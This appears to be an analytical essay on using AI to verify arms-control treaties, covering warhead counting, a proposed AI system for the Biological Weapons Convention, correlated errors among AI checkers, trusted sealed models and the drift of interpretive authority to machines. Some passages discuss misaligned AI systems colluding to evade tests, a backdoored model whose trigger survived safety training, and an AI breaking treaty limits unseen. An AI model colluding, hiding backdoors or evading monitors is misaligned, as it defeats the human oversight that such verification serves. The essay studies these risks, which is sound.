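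Satellites are weakest at counting the warheads on a missile, which is where the loss of New START matters most. The Federation of American Scientists warns in its summary of *Inspections Without Inspectors* that the United States and Russia could now "upload hundreds of additional warheads" onto missiles they already have. The missile's nose hides the warheads even when the silo lid is open. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and count the objects on its front end. A program with only satellite images would have to infer an upload from indirect signs, such as lorries travelling between a warhead store and a silo. Routine maintenance also needs lorries, so the program would be estimating why a lorry made a journey, and an official who looked at the same images could not confirm or reject the estimate.

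The inspected state would also know when the satellite would pass overhead. It could park decoys in the open, move launchers between passes or keep some indoors, out of the satellite's view. Each side would probably keep its image-recognition model secret as well, since a rival with a copy could practise evading it. The two governments might then reach different counts and have no way to compare how they reached them. Sharing the photographs would solve part of this problem, much as sharing raw recordings does for the test ban.

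The greatest obstacle is probably political. A government that no longer admits inspectors may also refuse to open its silos for a satellite. But opening a lid for an hour, as the proposal requires, exposes much less of a base than a visit by foreign officers does. The proposal looks sound for confirming how many launchers a willing state has, but to confirm the number of warheads, it would need AI to draw conclusions that the pictures can't support.

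### An AI verification system for biological weapons

The most prominent official proposal for AI verification concerns the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty with the weakest checks. The convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or keeping germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added verification, but the United States rejected it in 2001.

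On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and neither the White House nor the State Department released a document explaining the plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. Jean Pascal Zanders, who wrote the article and has attended meetings of the Convention for 29 years, doubts that the president had a concrete system in mind.

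More detail was due on 15 December, at an American event in Geneva during the annual meeting of the Convention's members. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. The main speaker, Under Secretary of State for Arms Control Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early, trace an attack to its source and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would establish that such a system worked, and how to keep states from losing confidence in it, the officials avoided the question.

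Zanders concludes that the proposal contained almost nothing about verification. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, accepts that AI cannot close the gap by itself but thinks diplomats were wrong to focus on the technical details. An American president had spoken in favour of verifying the Convention after more than two decades of American resistance, and Russia had called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel advised other governments to build on this quickly, for example by asking for American AI tools to help poorer states with their reports. He also warned, before the Geneva event, that the administration's interest might fade.

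The evidence since then fits Zanders's reading better. Despite its praise, Russia blocked the agenda of the December meeting, which ended after a day. DiNanno's own role shows the difficulty with a system "that everyone can trust". Two months after Geneva, he publicly accused China of nuclear testing, on evidence that the test-ban organisation considered insufficient. China would be unlikely to accept an American program's account of Chinese laboratories.

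In 2026 the members returned to the older question of whether to have verification at all. A working group they created in 2022 met in February and August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports on the August session, describes small groups of delegates negotiating the mandate of another working group, which would study compliance and verification. The United States questioned the phrase "legally-binding". India wanted any future arrangement to apply equally to all. By the end of the week the delegates had agreed on nearly all the wording about what the new group might discuss. Any of them can still withdraw that agreement, because no paragraph is final until they adopt the whole report by consensus. In opening remarks, the chair mentioned the use of AI to design viruses not seen in nature.

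The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, and it reports to a conference in 2027. So far the United States has named some tasks that AI might help with, but it has not said what data a verification system would use, who would run the system, what would count as a sign of a violation, or how a state could answer an accusation.

### Why lawful biology looks the same

Even a detailed design would run into a problem with the evidence. Under the test-ban treaty, proof of a nuclear explosion is close to proof of a violation, but the Biological Weapons Convention forbids very few physical activities outright. Its first article bans holding germs and toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A state is allowed to grow anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine but not to use as a weapon, and the bacteria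 may be identical in both cases.

Most signs that software could pick up from a distance have at least two explanations:

| What software might notice | A lawful explanation | An unlawful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An institute orders many more fermenters | It is preparing a vaccination campaign | It is producing an agent in bulk |
| A group of scientists stops publishing | It lost its funding or is applying for a patent | Its work has become secret |
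| An army opens a high-containment laboratory | It is testing protective equipment | It is developing weapons |
| A company orders DNA from a dangerous virus | It is designing a diagnostic test | It is trying to rebuild the virus |

Nuclear inspectors can weigh material and compare the total with a state's records. Germs multiply, so a state could grow a large stock from a small vial and then destroy it, and this kind of accounting would not reveal it. A laboratory can also clean its equipment before inspectors arrive, and companies have legitimate reasons to keep their methods from foreign inspectors.

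An AI system could still combine many weak signs. If an institute stopped publishing, bought fermenters and came under military control in the same year, these facts together would be stronger evidence of a secret weapons programme than any one of them alone. But preparations for an epidemic might also explain all three, and combining signs helps only to the extent that they have separate innocent causes. The system would also need examples of secret weapons programmes to learn how often such patterns accompany them, and historians know of very few.

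### Twelve alarms and two violations

Even a very accurate system will raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a program monitors 1,000 laboratories, two of which are making weapons, and it flags 99 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of the other laboratories. It would flag about 12 laboratories, of which about ten would be following the rules.

- Of the two violators, it flags 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 on average.
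- Of the 998 lawful laboratories, it flags 998 × 0.01 = 9.98 on average.

The total is about 12 flags, of which about two are right. A minister told that a "99 per cent accurate" system had flagged a foreign laboratory might feel almost certain of a violation, but the probability would be about one in six.

Those error rates are too optimistic for biology. A sign such as a jump in equipment orders might appear at 30 per cent of weapons laboratories and 3 per cent of lawful ones. The program would then raise about 31 flags a year, and in many years all of them would be false.

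Whether one in six is a bad result depends on how the list is used. Inspectors who could visit only a dozen laboratories a year would find it very useful, since it would nearly always lead them to both violators. But if the list were treated as a set of verdicts, ten innocent laboratories would stand accused. NET-VISA's false events don't lead to such accusations, because analysts delete them before anyone blames a country. When the Vienna data centre chose how much past data to train the program on, it gave a false event a tenth of the weight of a missed one. A government that expected sanctions after every flag would choose very different weights, and two governments might never agree on them.

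A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would very likely still flag both violators and would clear about 99% of the wrongly flagged laboratories. But if the program flagged a vaccine plant because of its fermenters, another program using the same purchasing data would probably flag it too.

The 99 per cent figure would also be hard to confirm. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system misses no more than one violation in a hundred, a tester would need about 300 known violations, and the system would have to catch every one. Arora and his colleagues had 832 events from a single week. A tester of biological verification could create test cases by asking experts to imagine weapons programmes and the traces they would leave. This would show whether the software recognises what the experts thought of, but a real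 violator would try something else.

The data would also be uneven. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* notes that 113 states submitted the annual reports requested under the Convention, and that 74 of them kept theirs from the public. The Convention had 189 members by August 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), so a system that relied on public reports would cover 39 states, about a fifth of the membership. It would find the most anomalies in countries that publish the most. A government whose openness drew suspicion might well start to restrict its reports.

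Given these problems, the *Georgetown* article sensibly recommends that states treat a flag as a lead for a human analyst, never as a judgement, and that they try this out in a voluntary one-year pilot using public information. The flagged state would receive notice and the reasons, and would have time to reply in writing. If doubts remained, the parties would use the consultations that the Convention already provides for.

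Such a pilot would be cheap, and it might improve the annual reports even if it never found a violation. But without inspections, most of its leads would stay unresolved. A nuclear inspector with a lead can ask to see the building, whereas under the Biological Weapons Convention a government with an unanswered question can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Officials would be tempted to treat the program's score as an answer because they would have no other evidence.

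### Yellow rain

Long before AI, governments argued over whether they had made this kind of mistake. In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of attacking villages in Laos and Cambodia with poisons made from fungi. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft, a yellow substance that fell like rain, and people who then became ill and died. An American laboratory found fungal toxins in a few samples from the region.

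Other scientists found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen. American officials suggested that the pollen might be part of the weapon. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues proposed more simply that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. The pollen grains had lost their contents, as they do when bees digest them. On a trip to Thailand, members of the group stood under a swarm and got covered in yellow spots. British and American military laboratories tested many more samples and could not find the toxins. A UN team that investigated the charge reached no firm conclusion, partly because it could not get to the places in question.

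Most scientists who have studied the case now think the spots came from bees, although some researchers still think some kind of attack took place. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation. Both sides had the same leaves to examine, but they disagreed about how far to trust the refugees, which laboratory was right and how likely the Soviet Union was to do such a thing.

A modern system could have helped by comparing hundreds of interviews for inconsistencies, matching the reported attacks with flight records, or searching the literature on bees, which the American investigators seem not to have consulted early on. But any starting probability it used for a secret Soviet weapon would have favored one side of the argument. And if its developers had trained it on the American government's list of attacks, it would have learned to treat yellow spots on leaves as a sign of chemical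 warfare.

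## When two checks are independent

Second opinions from other laboratories undermined the American accusation about yellow rain. A government that doubts an AI system's draft or finding may want a second opinion from another AI system. The most natural arrangement is for each side to use its own AI to check the other's. This helps less the more often both systems go wrong in the same cases.

### Shared causes and control

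A check is independent if its errors do not share a cause with the errors of the thing it checks, and if the party relying on the check controls it. Running a second copy of a program may reveal that one computer crashed, but it is not an independent check, because if the program mistakes covered missile silos for grain stores, both copies will make that mistake.

A check can meet one condition and fail the other. A state that builds its checker from a model its rival has released for free can run it on its own guarded machines, but the model may share the blind spots of the rival's system. If the state instead rents a very different system from a company in the rival's country, the blind spots may differ, but the rival government could order the company to change the system.

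*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems may share when one checks the other's software: training data, an ancestor model, the developer's training methods, the surrounding tools, the type of checking method, and the standard they check against. Buying the second system from a different company changes the developer's methods and perhaps the ancestor model, but most companies train on much the same public text. The standard is a particular problem for treaties. If the text is flawed, as with the cap that a laboratory can evade by splitting its training run, two systems that check the laboratory's conduct against it will both report compliance.

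Ghanem also points out that independence is a property of a pair rather than of a single checker. The same checker can be independent of one system and share errors with another. A human analyst who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine, so a ministry should have its analysts write down their own findings first.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a violation with probability p. The probability that both miss it is:

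P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one checker tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same violations. The first term is what independent checkers would give. The second is the covariance, which equals r times the variance of a single checker's misses, p(1 − p). With p at 5 per cent, the results are:

| Correlation r | Missed if either alarm is enough | Missed if both must agree |
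|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

A second checker cuts missed violations by a factor of twenty if it is independent of the first, but only halves them if the correlation between the two is 0.5. If rivals insist that both their systems agree before anyone alleges a violation (last column), the second system makes missed violations more common. It also reduces false accusations, which matters when violations are rare. The parties could start consultations when either system raises an alarm and reserve sanctions for cases where both do.

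Two systems that share nothing except the task can still have correlated misses, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose each checker misses 1 per cent of easy violations, which make up nine in ten, and 41 per cent of hard ones. Each checker then misses 5 per cent overall, and both miss about 1.7 per cent, nearly seven times the 0.25 per cent expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is about 0.3. A state that plans to cheat will prefer hard violations, which both checkers miss 17 per cent of the time. An error rate measured on random test cases can therefore greatly understate how often cheating would go undetected.

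### How often AI systems make the same mistake

Engineers had this problem with human programmers long before AI. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They varied the model, the surrounding tools and the programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test. When these programs were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from parts of the specification that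 were especially hard or ambiguous. This is a bad sign for treaties, which contain deliberate ambiguities.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. So correlated checkers can be well worth having, as long as nobody multiplies their error rates as if they were independent.

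Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13 and 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but accurate models shared more errors even when their developers and designs differed. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A government therefore can't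 assume that two models will make independent errors just because they come from different companies.

The most recent results are for models close to the current best. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula above gives a similar ratio. With that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8 per cent of the time would both be wrong in 4.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.64 per cent if their errors were independent.

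Part of this correlation may come from errors in the answer key, since good judges will all appear wrong on any question where the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to a tenth of the key's answers and found little effect, but their panel used much weaker models, for which a few bad answers would matter less.

Adding more judges of the same kind adds little evidence. Hossain and colleagues use an approximation in which n judges carry about as much statistical information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between judges. The three leading models therefore count as 1.4 independent judges, and a hundred with the same correlation would count as fewer than 1.8. These figures do not predict how often the majority will be right.

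The evidence is no better for legal interpretation, which treaty verdicts depend on. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the correct answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but a vote could not identify which one. Unlike an exam question, a disputed treaty term often has no official answer, so two governments whose models agreed on a reading could easily mistake a shared bias for the correct interpretation.

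A unanimous answer can also be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models agreed on the wrong answer to 6 of 198 science problems. On inspection, two of these were not genuine shared errors. In the other four, the models had all applied the same convention or rule of thumb where it did not fit.

### Choosing a more different checker

Since the correlation varies from pair to pair, a government can look for a checker unlike the system it wants to check. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested a way to find one without access to the models' internals. They compressed 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts, singly and in pairs. Two responses have patterns in common if they take up much less space compressed together than separately. Models that differed more by this measure shared fewer errors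 on ten unrelated sets of questions. Shared failure, corrected for chance, was about half as high among the most different pairs as among the most similar, but still above what chance would produce.

Mixing strong and weak models is another option. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small, freely available ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so the mixed panel's majority was right less often (91.5 per cent) than the three leading models from different companies (93.3 per cent). A small model would be more useful for raising questions for human analysts than for voting.

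Changing the method of checking may help more than changing the model. *Theoria* (2026) compared a system that checks an argument through a series of rewriting steps with two AI judges that assess the argument as a whole. When at least one of any two methods got a problem wrong, both got it wrong only 14 to 36 per cent of the time. Only 15 problems caused any error, so the exact percentages mean little, but the low overlap is what one would expect if methods with different weaknesses fail on different problems. A treaty body could likewise pair a language model that reads documents with a fixed program that adds up electricity use, or with an inspector who counts machines.

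The choice of checker can also bias the result. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' real accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If both findings hold for the systems that states use, each side's AI will tend to overestimate the reliability of the other's.

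A test of independence needs cases with known answers. Ghanem suggests comparing how often a checker misses the other system's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from an unrelated source. For a treaty draft, a ministry could mix loopholes that the drafting AI is known to have written with loopholes written by the ministry's own lawyers. If the checker misses 30 per cent of the AI's loopholes and 10 per cent of the lawyers', it shares a weakness with the drafter. A single correlation figure can hide such a weakness. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that a group of judges with a common bias was wrong more often. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, even though the panel's majority decisions became less reliable.

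These measurements all concern mistakes, not deliberate cooperation. Two misaligned systems that cooperated could behave well in every test and fail together only when it mattered, so a low correlation in tests would not rule out cooperation. A government can make cooperation harder by keeping the systems from communicating and by choosing checkers whose developers have opposing interests, as in the fictional mutual test, where the examiner had no stake in protecting its rival. The government can't confirm from the systems' answers alone that these precautions have worked, so it also needs evidence that does not pass through either system.

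### Equipment that both host and inspector must trust

Inspectors have faced the control problem before, with much simpler machines. Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle nuclear warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds one. A detector could measure the container's radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. So engineers put the detector behind an "information barrier", a sealed unit that compares the measurement with agreed criteria, such as a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium, and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996, and Britain and Norway later developed one together.

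The host state worries that this unit secretly records the measurement, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green whatever it measures. Neither will accept a unit that the other has built alone, and once the unit has measured a real warhead, the host will not let the inspector take the unit away for examination.

Joint design partly solves this problem. Both sides agree on plans simple enough for their own engineers to understand every component, and they watch each other build the units. Random selection then protects against tampering. Suppose the parties build twenty identical units. The inspector picks ten at random to take apart, then picks one of the remaining ten to use. If the host has rigged one unit, the inspector has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, and the rigged unit has only a 5 per cent chance of being used. If the host has rigged two, the chance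 that one is used and neither is discovered falls slightly, to 4.7 per cent, while the chance of discovery rises to about 76 per cent.

Random selection does not protect against a flaw in the shared design, because all twenty units have it. Even a correct green light shows only that the object meets the criteria. A state could put plutonium in the container and keep the warhead, so inspectors also need to track containers from the missile to the dismantling plant.

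*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, applies the same precautions to devices that would monitor AI chips. Both sides would vet a simple, public design. The host would scan the devices, take a random sample apart, and physically limit what they can transmit. The inspecting side would look for signs of tampering. For heavier analysis, the paper proposes small "trusted clusters" of computers, which the inspecting side would supply and run while the host would guard the building and decide what information may leave. Vetting a cluster is much harder than vetting a detector with two lights, since a modern chip has billions of parts that neither side can examine one by one.

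### A model that sees both sides' secrets

An information barrier can apply only criteria that engineers have written down in advance. It could not determine from a laboratory's notebooks whether the work has a peaceful purpose. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, proposes using an AI model for questions of this kind. The model would act as a trusted third party in an environment that restricts what goes in and out, controls where information can flow, and keeps no memory afterwards. Cryptographic methods can already compute some answers from private data without revealing it, but they are not yet practical for many tasks that a capable model can do.

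To check for biological weapons work, a state could give the model a laboratory's notebooks, and a suspicious neighbour could add secret intelligence about the same laboratory. The model would read both and report only whether they were consistent with the declared vaccine work, so neither government would see the other's papers.

The state whose notebooks go in must verify that:

- only the agreed answer can leave, and only in a fixed form;
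- the machine keeps nothing once it has answered;
- nobody can keep asking questions, since twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one item among a million.

The neighbour that relies on the answer must verify that:

- the model in the machine is the one that both sides examined;
- the notebooks are genuine and complete;
- the model treats text in the notebooks as evidence and never as an instruction;
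- training has not given the model a hidden tendency to favour the other side.

The neighbour has secrets of its own in the machine as well, so it needs the same assurances about leaks.

Engineers can already do some of this. A short digital fingerprint can show whether a model's weights have changed. Some chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets several parties submit encrypted data to one program they have all inspected, then confirms that this program produced the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used the feature in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But they doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a determined state, and note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chips.

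The model cannot determine whether the notebooks are genuine, so somebody would still have to visit the laboratory. The hidden tendency is even harder to check for, because examining the weights does not reliably reveal one. Ghanem cites an experiment, not yet peer reviewed, in which researchers trained a model to write vulnerable software when a certain trigger appeared, and later safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

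Parties that rely on the same jointly trusted model also lose a second opinion. Both are exposed to the same errors, so r equals 1. They could recover some independence if each placed its own model in the sealed environment and both answers were released. If the answers disagreed, the parties would learn that at least one model was wrong without exposing either side's papers.

### RAND's six layers

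Baker and colleagues set out the most detailed scheme for verifying rules on AI itself. Parties would declare their large data centres and the work done there. Inspectors would then check that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else of importance, and that no large data centre was hidden. The scheme covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, so it would not reliably catch small projects.

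Six "layers" of verification could each, in principle, cover all four checks. Only the first three involve much technical analysis:

| Layer | What it observes | Does it need AI? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data that the chips process | No, but AI could help | Features that withstand a hostile state, and chips that include them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | No, but AI could help | Suitable taps, trusted clusters and a way to match traffic to declared work |
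| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and other physical signs | No, but AI could help | Sensors, secure enclosures, trusted clusters and tests for faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | No | International agreement; the methods exist |
| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | No | International agreement; the methods exist |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and computer networks | No, though agencies may use it | Nothing new, but its success is uncertain |

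The technical layers could use fixed programs, human auditors or AI auditors. Fixed programs are the easiest for both sides to inspect, but their programmers must anticipate every kind of evidence. Human auditors can investigate unexpected evidence, but they remember the secrets they see. AI auditors can also investigate it, and the parties can erase their memory afterwards. Confidentiality therefore gives states a strong reason to choose AI auditors, even though their judgement is the hardest for states to verify. Baker and colleagues assume that only fixed programs are available when they work out the technical details, so their scheme does not depend on AI auditors.

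They call the layers "largely independent", which seems truer of layers in different halves of the table than of layers in the same half. A power meter and a whistleblower have very different weaknesses. But network taps and analog sensors may both depend on the same trusted clusters, so a flaw in those clusters could defeat both. The three personnel layers all assume that many people know what a laboratory is doing. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to its Gemini models. If AI systems take over more of the research, all three layers will weaken together. A scheme is also limited by its weakest check, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if a party could hide another one.

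It is uncertain how soon the missing parts could exist. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think rules on AI work in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Their scheme would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every obstacle they found, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until engineers have built the equipment and others have tried to break it.

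### If every AI component is suspect

If a government decides that it can't trust any AI system, including its own, all six layers could still work, provided the treaty only limits how much computing each state may use and where. The three personnel layers can already work with human questioners and analysts. Once the three technical layers exist, they could run on fixed programs that people write, or can at least read and check.

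There are fewer independent checks if the party breaking the rules is an AI system acting without its government's knowledge. Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal only what people know, and nobody may know about the violation. Intelligence agencies might notice unexplained purchases or network traffic, but they are used to looking for human plans. Verification then depends mainly on the three technical layers, none of which is ready for use against a determined opponent.

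No layer is sufficient to verify a rule about what an AI system wants or how it will behave. Monitors can check computing but not goals, as the decoy treaty illustrates. Inspectors could test the model, but using a second AI system to judge its answers would bring back the problem of shared errors. Governments in this position would do better to limit computing, which they can measure with equipment they understand, than to accept each other's assurances about what their AI systems intend.

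## Who decides what the treaty means

Even a limit on computing needs someone to decide what it covers. A meter can show how much electricity a data centre used, but not whether the computing that produced training material for the next model counts towards the treaty's cap. Whoever can settle that question for all the parties has interpretive authority.

Having the authority to interpret a treaty is different from interpreting it correctly, influencing how others interpret it, or enforcing an interpretation. A scholar might publish the best reading of "deployed" for the missiles in the repair shop, but both governments could ignore it. If the governments had agreed to accept a tribunal's rulings, even a mistaken ruling would bind them. The test-ban data centre in Vienna influences governments' judgements but cannot bind them. A state that imposes sanctions enforces its own reading, but the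 accused state may still reject it. In the AI Futures Project's stories, Consensus-1 both interprets the treaty and controls the machines that enforce it.

A disagreement between a verification system and a government shows who has authority over the treaty's meaning. If the government can reject the system's reading and the other parties still treat the question as open, the system is only an adviser. If everyone acts on the system's reading until its operators change it, authority has moved from the governments to the system. Accuracy tests can't reveal this, because accuracy doesn't determine how much authority a system has.

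### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. An agreed statement attached to the treaty covered future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. If anyone created them, the parties would discuss specific limits.

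In 1983 President Ronald Reagan started a large research programme on missile defence, much of it meant for space. Until then, American officials had generally read the treaty as allowing research on space lasers but not tests of them in space. In October 1985 the administration announced a broader reading. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the ban on development and testing covered only the kinds of equipment that existed in 1972. He held that the agreed statement governed later inventions and restricted only their deployment.

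Both sides had plenty of evidence in the text, the secret negotiating record, the explanations officials gave the Senate before it approved the treaty, and thirteen years of practice. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the new reading, as did the Soviet Union. Paul Nitze, who had served on Smith's delegation, came to support it. Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, studied the record and concluded in 1987 that it did not support the administration's reading.

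The dispute was settled politically. Within days of the announcement, after protests from allies and Congress, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad reading was justified but that the programme would keep to the narrow one. In 1987 Congress restricted funding for tests, which had much the same effect. In 1988 the Senate approved another missile treaty on the condition that the United States interpret it as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

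The evidence helped, because Nunn's study gave Congress a good reason to act, but nobody had the power to declare the broad reading wrong for both parties. If an AI system had read the whole record in an hour and rated the narrow reading 90 per cent likely to be correct, it would only have added support for Smith and Nunn's position. It could have settled the matter only if both governments had agreed in advance to accept its answer, and a government that hoped to test space lasers had a strong reason to refuse.

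### How authority could move without a decision

States might also lose interpretive authority to a verification system without ever agreeing to give it up. The argument that this would happen has five steps:

1. People must make vague terms exact before a machine can apply them.
2. Whoever sets the exact thresholds interprets the treaty.
3. The machine's verdicts come too fast, or in too great a number, for governments to review.
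4. Governments therefore defer to them.
5. In time, the machine's practice becomes the accepted meaning of the treaty.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) shows why a treaty needs exact terms. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

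Language models weaken this step because they can apply a vague term directly. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), contrasts them with older legal software, for which programmers had to turn each rule into code. A model can assess whether a vaccine plant serves a "peaceful purpose" and give reasons for its answer. However, the model still has to set a boundary for the term. The parties can read a written threshold such as 10²⁴, but they can learn where a model's boundary lies only from its answers in individual cases.

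Thresholds need not transfer power if the states choose them. Scher and colleagues point out that numerical caps are common in treaties and prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative language. The dispute over the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests supports their claim. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of likely breaches, and critics replied that the officials were using a formula suited to Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of a seismic wave. Suppose that a tenfold larger explosion adds 0.75 to the measured magnitude, and that the firmer Soviet ground adds 0.3. An analyst who ignores the difference in ground will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.5, so a lawful test of 100 kilotons will look like 250. Because this dispute was about measurement, the joint measurements of 1988 could help to resolve it, whereas the two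 governments could not have settled by measurement whether the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty covered lasers.

The objection fails if someone else can change the number later. MIRI's draft creates a technical body whose director-general may change the training thresholds immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. This is a power to change the rule, which goes beyond interpreting it. If the director-general relied on an AI system to determine when a threshold had become dangerous, the system would have a large share in that power.

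AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could decide what unclear treaty terms mean far more often than international courts do. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that a single agent will make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. If a state ran 10,000 agents that each made 100,000 decisions a year, and one decision in 10,000 depended on a treaty term with an unclear meaning, the agents would settle 100,000 such questions a year.

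Reviewers can check a sample instead of reading every decision. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would almost certainly include an example of any misreading that affected one decision in a hundred, but it would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching one that affected a single decision in a million, and that decision might be the one that mattered. Accusations should be few, so states can also insist that people review every one. Routine approvals are a harder problem, because nobody complains about them and they may contain most of the interpretation.

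Whether governments would defer to the AI depends on their interests. Courts offer some evidence that busy people may defer to it. In 2024 the American appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of disputed words, including whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman use his opinions as case studies in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. They warn against uncritical reliance on such tools and argue that interface design affects how judges use the answers. A treaty official who sees "violation, 93 per cent" on a screen will probably question the answer less than one who sees two competing readings with the evidence for each.

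But rival governments, unlike busy judges, have a stake in the result. Washington and Beijing both made stronger claims about the seismic signals of June 2020 than the test-ban organisation did. An accused state will contest a machine's verdict for the same reasons it would contest a human one. Governments with no analysts of their own and no direct interest in the case seem more likely to defer. If most of them treat the verdict as settled, the accused state may be alone in its reading.

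The last step has some basis in law. Interpreters must consider how the parties have applied a treaty, if that practice "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". A billion machine decisions that no official has read don't establish an agreement between governments. Yet silence can count against a state, as it did against Thailand in the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case. A government that received the system's decisions every month for ten years without objecting might struggle to reject them later. The parties could prevent this with a clause stating that the system's output doesn't count as their practice unless they adopt it in writing.

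All five steps must hold for the conclusion to follow. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would have about a one-in-three chance. That is still a serious risk for a treaty meant to last decades. But the parties need to break only one step, and the clause on practice and human review of accusations both cost little compared with monitoring equipment.

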